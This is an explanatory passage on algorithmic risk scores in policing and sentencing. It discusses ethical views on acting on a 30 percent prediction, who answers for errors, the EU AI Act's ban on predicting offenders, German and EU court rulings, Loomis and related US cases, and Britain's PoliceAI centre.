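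He also matches the required probability to the response. For a stop in the street, about 30 percent of flagged people should have just committed a serious crime, be committing one or be about to. He takes the figure from a survey of federal judges, who on average equated it with the "reasonable suspicion" a stop requires. Long surveillance might need 50 percent. Confinement needs clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers conventionally put at 75 percent. (His AUC standard borrows that last figure, although an AUC doesn't measure anyone's risk.)

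Stevenson and Mayson (2022) set a stricter standard in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They weigh the harm detention does against the harm it prevents, and conclude that even short stays in jail do such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. They say no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* gives the example of a "high-risk" group in which 2.5 percent of people commit a violent offence within a month. Detaining 200 of them for that month would prevent five violent crimes, or one for every 40 people jailed. Research like Stevenson and Mayson's asks people how much time in jail they would accept to avoid being the victim of various crimes. Inquest points out that such surveys count only the harm to the detainee or the victim, and leave out the detainee's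 children and the victim's neighbours.

### What each view would allow at 30 percent

None of these writers discusses the man himself, so the entries below apply their arguments to him.

| | Offer of support | Police visit | Long surveillance | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harcourt | Only if everyone gets it | No | No | No |
| Susser | Yes, from a social worker | No | No | No |
| Zedner | Yes | Only if it isn't coercive | Only under strict limits | No |
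| Slobogin | Yes | Perhaps, but he can't be stopped without imminent danger | No, the risk is below 50% | No, the risk is below 75% |
| *Salerno* majority | Not at issue | Not at issue | Not at issue | No, he faces no charge |

Defenders and critics of prediction agree about detention in this case. Locking up 100 men like him for two years each would take 200 years of custody and stop 30 of them from offending, which is nearly seven years for each man stopped. To think that worthwhile, an official would have to consider missing one offender at least 2.3 times as bad as detaining a harmless man for two years.

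They also mostly agree that using predictions to help people is less objectionable than using them for policing. Susser thinks many of his objections weaken if social workers have the predictions instead of the police, because a social worker's duty is to the person on the list. Generalizing about a man to decide whether to offer him a job is much less troubling than doing so to decide whether to search him. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, also argues for a supportive response to risk.

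Harcourt is the exception. The criminologist Richard Berk asked what he should do if he could tell a mother that her eight-year-old had a one in three chance of killing someone by 18. Harcourt calls this his toughest case, but he still answers that the state should invest equally, and heavily, in all children, because extra help for one child probably takes more from the others than it gives that child. That is plausible if the budget is fixed and every child benefits about equally, but less so if the child at risk needs help that the others don't, such as treatment for trauma.

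The main disagreement is over the middle columns. A visit can be help or a threat. In Chicago, teams of officers visited people on the police list to warn them that they were under extra scrutiny. Susser says that such a visit can be embarrassing and demeaning, and can send a dangerous signal to others. Slobogin would allow police to act on such a list only if they treated everyone on it alike or chose people by a fixed rule, such as every fifth name. This would make visits fairer by keeping officers from reintroducing their own biases, but it would not make the visits more welcome.

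### Who answers for the mistake

Suppose a probation service visits only men whose predicted risk of offending is 40 percent or more. A man with a score of 30 percent gets no visit, and six months later he stabs a stranger. The officer followed the rule. The developer says the score was right, since about 30 in 100 men with that score would offend. The managers who chose the 40 percent threshold say they didn't have the staff for more visits.

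The developer, the managers and the officer may all have acted properly, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that anyone made a bad decision. But each can answer for the part they controlled. The developer has to show that the score was well calibrated. The managers have to defend the threshold, including the number of offences they expected below it. The officer has to answer for how he used any information he had about the man that the software lacked. If the man's sister had called to report a threat, for example, the score didn't excuse ignoring her call.

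This division fails if the officer is held responsible for a decision he can't control. An officer who sees only a colour or a label can't judge whether it is right, and one with 90 cases has no time to check. Calling him the final decision-maker then mainly protects the people who chose the software and the threshold.

The opposite mistake, detaining someone who would not have offended, is even harder to attribute because detention hides it. If officials had locked the man up and he was one of the 70 in 100 who would have stayed out of trouble, there would be no victim and no news story, and everyone involved could believe they had prevented a crime. An agency can estimate how many such people it holds, but it can't identify which ones they are.

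## Legal limits on delegation and ways to contest a score

The Dutch probation service was using OxRec, the tool that gave the man his 30 percent score, about 44,000 times a year when it came under investigation. The investigation found that the tool relied on outdated data, broke privacy law, risked discriminating and misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Yet a footnote in the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cites OxRec as an example of how prediction can help agencies with scarce resources.

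Several laws limit the data used to score a convicted person, what an official may do with the score, and what the agency must tell the person who was scored, but hardly any forbid the scoring itself.

### The European ban on predicting offenders

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to outlawing predictions that a particular person will commit a crime. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited selling or using an AI system that makes such predictions "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability or movements. *Recital 42*, a part of the act's preamble published on the European Commission's website, links the ban to the presumption of innocence. It gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as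 examples of characteristics on which nobody should be judged a future criminal.

Most cases depend on the word "solely". The Commission says any other element in the assessment must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile.

The ban also exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying guns. Officers may use software that combines the suspects' number-plate records with forecasts of where crime is likely. Running similar software on every car owner in the city to see who resembles a robber would probably break the ban.

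The European Commission has also published examples of "high-risk" systems, which agencies may use if they meet certain obligations. The last column of the table gives only rough comparisons, because the AI Act doesn't apply to American courts and police.

| Use | Status under the AI Act | Similar system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned | – |
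| Scoring children by the risk levels of their siblings and friends, then monitoring them | Probably banned | Chicago's first list |
| Estimating whether a defendant will offend before trial | High-risk | PSA, COMPAS |
| Estimating reoffending for parole or probation | High-risk | OxRec |
| Estimating the danger to a victim of domestic violence | High-risk | VioGén |
| Forecasting burglaries by neighbourhood | Neither | PredPol |
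| Reading number plates to find a particular vehicle | Neither | Flock's cameras |

The pre-trial example shows that the ban still permits a lot. The judge's tool in that example learned from the criminal histories of people in similar cases, and it also uses age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Police may not pick a man out as a future offender because of his debts, but once prosecutors accuse him of a serious offence, a judge may see a score that depends partly on his income. As in *Salerno*, the charge limits whom the state may make forecasts about, which protects people who have not been accused.

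The Commission's examples do not settle the case of the man with the 30 percent score. The Commission treats a conviction as a verifiable fact when the person is in prison or on probation, but he has finished his sentence, and an old assault is no evidence that he is involved in a new crime. A police force that scored him again using only his neighbourhood and marital status would probably break the ban, but it would have a reasonable defence if it also used his conviction.

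The ban does not cover forecasts about places, although the Commission would count a system as person-based if it used the crime rate of someone's neighbourhood to score that person. It also does not cover forecasts of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. The act as a whole exempts systems used only for national security, and the Future of Privacy Forum complains that the guidelines don't explain where national security ends and policing begins. The act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a points table drawn up by experts may fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties, however much it influences an officer.

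Breaking the crime-prediction ban can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that every case needs its own assessment. No regulator seems to have publicly enforced the ban against a police force yet. The same article also contains a newer ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented. The Commission says individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court under that ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

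### High-risk duties from December 2027

In high-risk cases, the act allows software to make predictions or recommendations but sets conditions on how people build and use it. Developers have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and keep logs. Agencies have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to interpret the output, recognise automation bias and stop using the system if it goes wrong. Giving officers this authority doesn't ensure that they use it. Spanish officers seldom changed the risk levels that VioGén computed.

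These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes policing, migration and the courts. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives the same date. According to Legal 500, the duties were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The new date doesn't depend on whether the standards are ready.

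A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its developers later change its design significantly. Systems for public authorities also have a final compliance deadline, which the original act set at 2 August 2030. If that date still stands, a police force that installs a tool in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to it could delay compliance for more than two and a half years.

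The act also gives people some means of contesting a decision. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system is entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, unless other laws restrict this right. But much of the documentation an agency would need to give that explanation is covered by the postponed duties. Police forces will also have to register their high-risk tools in a section of an EU database that the public can't see.

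### Joining police files in Germany

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited how police may analyse data before any score exists. It ruled that provisions in the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The provisions let police link previously unconnected databases in one platform and search across them (JURIST, *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional*, 2023). Hesse, which was already using software from the American data-analysis company Palantir, had until 30 September 2023 to change its law (International IDEA, *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional*, 2023). The Court declared Hamburg's provision void, as the claimants report in the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Trojans for the Office for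 the Protection of the Constitution*.

The Court allowed police to delegate searches and some predictions to software that combines their data, under conditions that get stricter as the software does more. It reasoned that joining records can reveal things about a person that no single file contains, so joining them interferes with that person's rights even if police collected every record lawfully. The severity of the interference depends on which data go in and what the software may do with them. Searching old burglary files for one break-in method is fairly mild. Software that combines all police files, including those on witnesses, and calculates how dangerous each person is would be severe. In severe cases, police need an "identifiable danger" (DW, *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'*, 2023) to something as important as life or liberty.

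On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said the Court had found automated analysis possible in principle and announced a legal basis for Bavaria's own platform, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Hesse amended its law and continued its automated analysis. It emerged in 2025 that the police in Baden-Württemberg had bought Palantir's software before state law allowed them to use it.

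Police in several German states already use automated data analysis, and bills would extend the power to the federal criminal police and the Federal Police (Rohrbach 2026, *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*). Rohrbach objects that officers would search far more data than they need, and that the bills leave open who would control the software and how anyone could challenge it. Another draft law would add sections 98d and 98e to the code of criminal procedure, covering biometric searches and automated analysis in investigations. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises its low thresholds and the lack of any need for a judge's approval. She also argues that platforms such as Palantir's Gotham increasingly help to decide which patterns count as suspicious and which investigations follow, so police would hand over part of the decision even if an officer formally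 approves it.

Two other criticisms suggest different remedies. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the Court explained in detail how lawmakers could make the analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases it covers, and that lawmakers have hardly done so. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the merged database itself. Before any search, police combine the records of suspects with those of victims, witnesses and bystanders, and the laws set no time limit and no threshold for whose data are included. If he is right, stricter rules on searching would not make these laws constitutional. Leaving out witnesses and victims and deleting old records would partly address both criticisms, but would also remove some of the links that investigators want. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, adds that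 such tools already regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act, while the constitutional limits are still largely unsettled.

Some governments worry more about the supplier. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said in June 2026 that his country could not accept new digital dependencies, and announced a system built with the French firm Chapsvision, according to *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa*. Palantir replies that sovereignty depends on who controls the data and the decisions, not only on the supplier's nationality. The company has a point about Botta's objection, because a French or German platform holding the same files would affect the same witnesses.

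A new Federal Police Act took effect on 28 October 2026. CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) reports that a last-minute addition by the governing coalition allows video surveillance to be equipped with pattern recognition and real-time face recognition software. The act also lets the data protection commissioner order the force to fix violations and requires a report on secret surveillance every two years. These are stronger checks than a police force's own ethics panel, but a report every two years comes too late to help anyone the software has wrongly flagged.

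### Passenger records and self-learning systems

The EU's Court of Justice had dealt with a similar problem in June 2022. Under an EU directive, airlines give governments their passengers' booking records, and software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, argued that this violated the privacy of millions of travellers. The Court let the directive stand but read it narrowly. A person has to review every match using objective criteria, and no authority may make a decision that harms a passenger based on the software alone.

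The Court had good reason to insist on the review. It noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when officials checked. Such a high error rate is expected when very few passengers are terrorists, and a country without human checks would mostly stop the wrong people.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems, meaning software that can change its criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention. They were concerned about legal remedies as well as mistakes, since a passenger would struggle to challenge a flag in court if nobody could work out the reason for it. The ruling is harder to apply to a model that learned its criteria from old data and has not changed since. Such a model might be allowed if officials know and have approved its criteria, but a complicated one would still be hard to explain to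 the passenger.

National courts have acted on the judgment. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the country's passenger-data law in 2023. In the Hesse and Hamburg case, the German judges also treated self-learning software as a special danger that would need special safeguards.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the outcome.

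An agency could evade this rule by having a computer produce the score and a clerk sign the letter. The Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the woman, and the bank couldn't explain it.

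The EU's law enforcement directive, not the GDPR, covers police work. It also bans purely automated decisions unless national law authorises them and provides for human intervention. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cite the SCHUFA ruling, but only on social scoring. If a court applied SCHUFA's reasoning to police, an agency that almost always followed its risk scores would have trouble claiming that its officers made the decisions, though a high rate of agreement would not settle the matter by itself.

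In a second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what a company has to disclose. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month. The Court said that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, and that it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against her right to an explanation. From such an explanation, the imaginary car thief would have learned that being a year older would have lowered his score.

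Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Organisations may now generally let a machine take a significant decision, as long as they tell the person, let them object and provide a human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The act makes a similar change for police, so they can, in principle, delegate the final decision to a machine. They can also delay the safeguards when an investigation or national security requires it, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The act counts a decision as automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will have to settle much the same question as the judges in the SCHUFA case.

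### *Loomis* and secret formulas

American defendants have no general right like Article 22, so they rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating at sentencing and gave him six years.

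In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula the company kept secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it wrongly took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he had seen the report and could check the facts in it, most of which came from public records or his own answers. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required the report to carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

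The ruling lets a judge consider a prediction but not let it decide the sentence, a limit that is almost impossible to enforce. A judge who has read "high risk" is unlikely to say in court that it added a year to the sentence, and because of anchoring she may not know that it did. She also can't tell from a warning how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court itself had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked.

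Later courts have sometimes required more disclosure. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court ordered a new sentencing because the judge had refused to let the defendant see his full risk assessment, including his answers and how they were scored. Two New Jersey rulings deal more directly with trade secrecy. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered a company to show the defence the source code of its DNA-matching program, subject to a confidentiality order. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another panel gave a defendant the right to details of the face-recognition software that had helped police identify him, including its error rates. Both cases concerned evidence of guilt, where defendants have stronger rights than at sentencing, so a court could decline to extend them to risk scores. But they show that a court can protect a company's secrets and still let the defence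 examine its program.

### What a defendant needs

The information a defendant needs depends on the objection, and the simplest objection is that a fact is wrong. Suppose a man has 4 points on the PSA's missed-court scale, 2 of them for one missed hearing. If a clerk entered that hearing twice, he would have 6 points and his score would rise from 4 to 5. Under the rules Dane County used during its trial of the PSA, that alone could change the recommendation from a signature bond to cash bail. His lawyer can find the error in minutes and show what it changed. With COMPAS, the lawyer could not show this because the formula is secret.

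A lawyer who argues that a correct score is misleading needs figures from her own district, because the same PSA score may not mean the same risk in two districts, as the New Mexico figures suggested. To challenge the cut-off, she needs the county to disclose it and explain why it chose that level. In practice she also needs an expert and more time than a short bail hearing allows.

Drivers stopped on a tip from Border Patrol have even less opportunity to challenge a score. In *Whren v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court held that a traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive. The driver can contest whether he was speeding, but the prediction that led police to him may never come up in court, so he may never learn that there was a score to challenge.

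### PoliceAI and Britain's missing rules

Britain relies less on lawsuits and more on PoliceAI, its £75 million national centre, which opened in June 2026. Statewatch's *England and Wales* quotes Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, as saying that the centre must test tools "with rigorous evaluation, and then spread them like wildfire through policing". These two tasks may conflict, because a centre that exists partly to spread tools has an incentive to play down bad test results.

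The centre has many AI tools to test. Researchers at the Probable Futures project found 70 uses of AI in criminal justice in England and Wales, with 27 in active use and 27 in trials. West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case to score how likely individuals are to reoffend, and Lincolnshire Police have a tool that flags children at risk of exploitation. In the EU, both would probably be classed as high-risk and subject to legal duties from December 2027. No law in England and Wales deals specifically with police use of AI, although data protection law applies. The government planned to introduce legislation on facial recognition later in 2026, but it would not cover risk scores.

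William Webster, the official who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, says his office has found no evidence that forces follow the national model for buying new technology. The government has promised a national register of police AI tools, but Statewatch points out that the register may omit anything exempt from freedom-of-information law and that forces do not seem to be required to complete it. Ministers say only that they expect chief constables to fill it in and "will act" if they don't.

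Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, argues that forces should not have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. In *Police use of AI*, written for the civil liberties group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) agrees that waiting each time would be impractical. She proposes a single framework for all such tools, a regulator with real powers, and a requirement that police forces seeking money for new technology first show that it works and respects people's rights. She thinks PoliceAI could become that regulator, but it would need the power to regulate both the police and AI.

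Her evidence is that voluntary promises have failed. In 2023 every chief constable in England and Wales signed a covenant to use AI transparently and accountably. In 2025 West Midlands Police banned fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, using false information from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot that officers had not properly checked. The police in Bristol had an ethics group that never met. A regulator could at least have demanded the missing records, though these examples don't show that it would have caught the mistakes.

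### American states and cities

The United States has no consistent national rules on police AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. More than a dozen states regulate related tools such as facial recognition, drones or plate readers. California and Utah have passed laws requiring officers to disclose when they use generative AI to write police reports. These laws matter to defendants because a report may be the main account of their arrest, but the laws don't cover scores.

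Idaho has an unusually strong disclosure law for pretrial risk tools. Passed in 2019, it requires the documents and data behind a tool to be open to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculation of their own scores, and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure. Judges may still use predictions and recommendations. The law would have given Loomis most of what he asked for if he had been awaiting trial in Idaho.

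In 2018 California's legislature voted to replace money bail with a system based on risk assessment. The bail industry forced a referendum on the law, which some civil rights groups also opposed because they distrusted the algorithms. Voters rejected the law in November 2020, so California's courts kept money bail.

A few cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, was the first, in June 2020, and New Orleans and Oakland followed within months. These bans cover even predictions about places, which the EU allows. They were fairly easy to pass. Santa Cruz had stopped using PredPol about three years earlier, so its ban took no tool away from its police. The ban will be tested if a company offers forecasts as one feature of a larger product.

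Companies now sell platforms that search body-camera footage, case files and camera networks together. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, fears that officers will ask such a system for the most likely suspect and then work backwards to see whether the answer is right. A law against forecasting crime wouldn't clearly cover that question, because the crime has already happened.

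Logs of who searched for what can help detect misuse, but they don't show whether a result was correct. Flock keeps permanent records of searches, and a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April to using its cameras and police databases to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. At least 30 cities have ended or cancelled contracts for plate readers since early 2025, amid concerns about surveillance and data sharing, without having to prove in court that a search had gone wrong.
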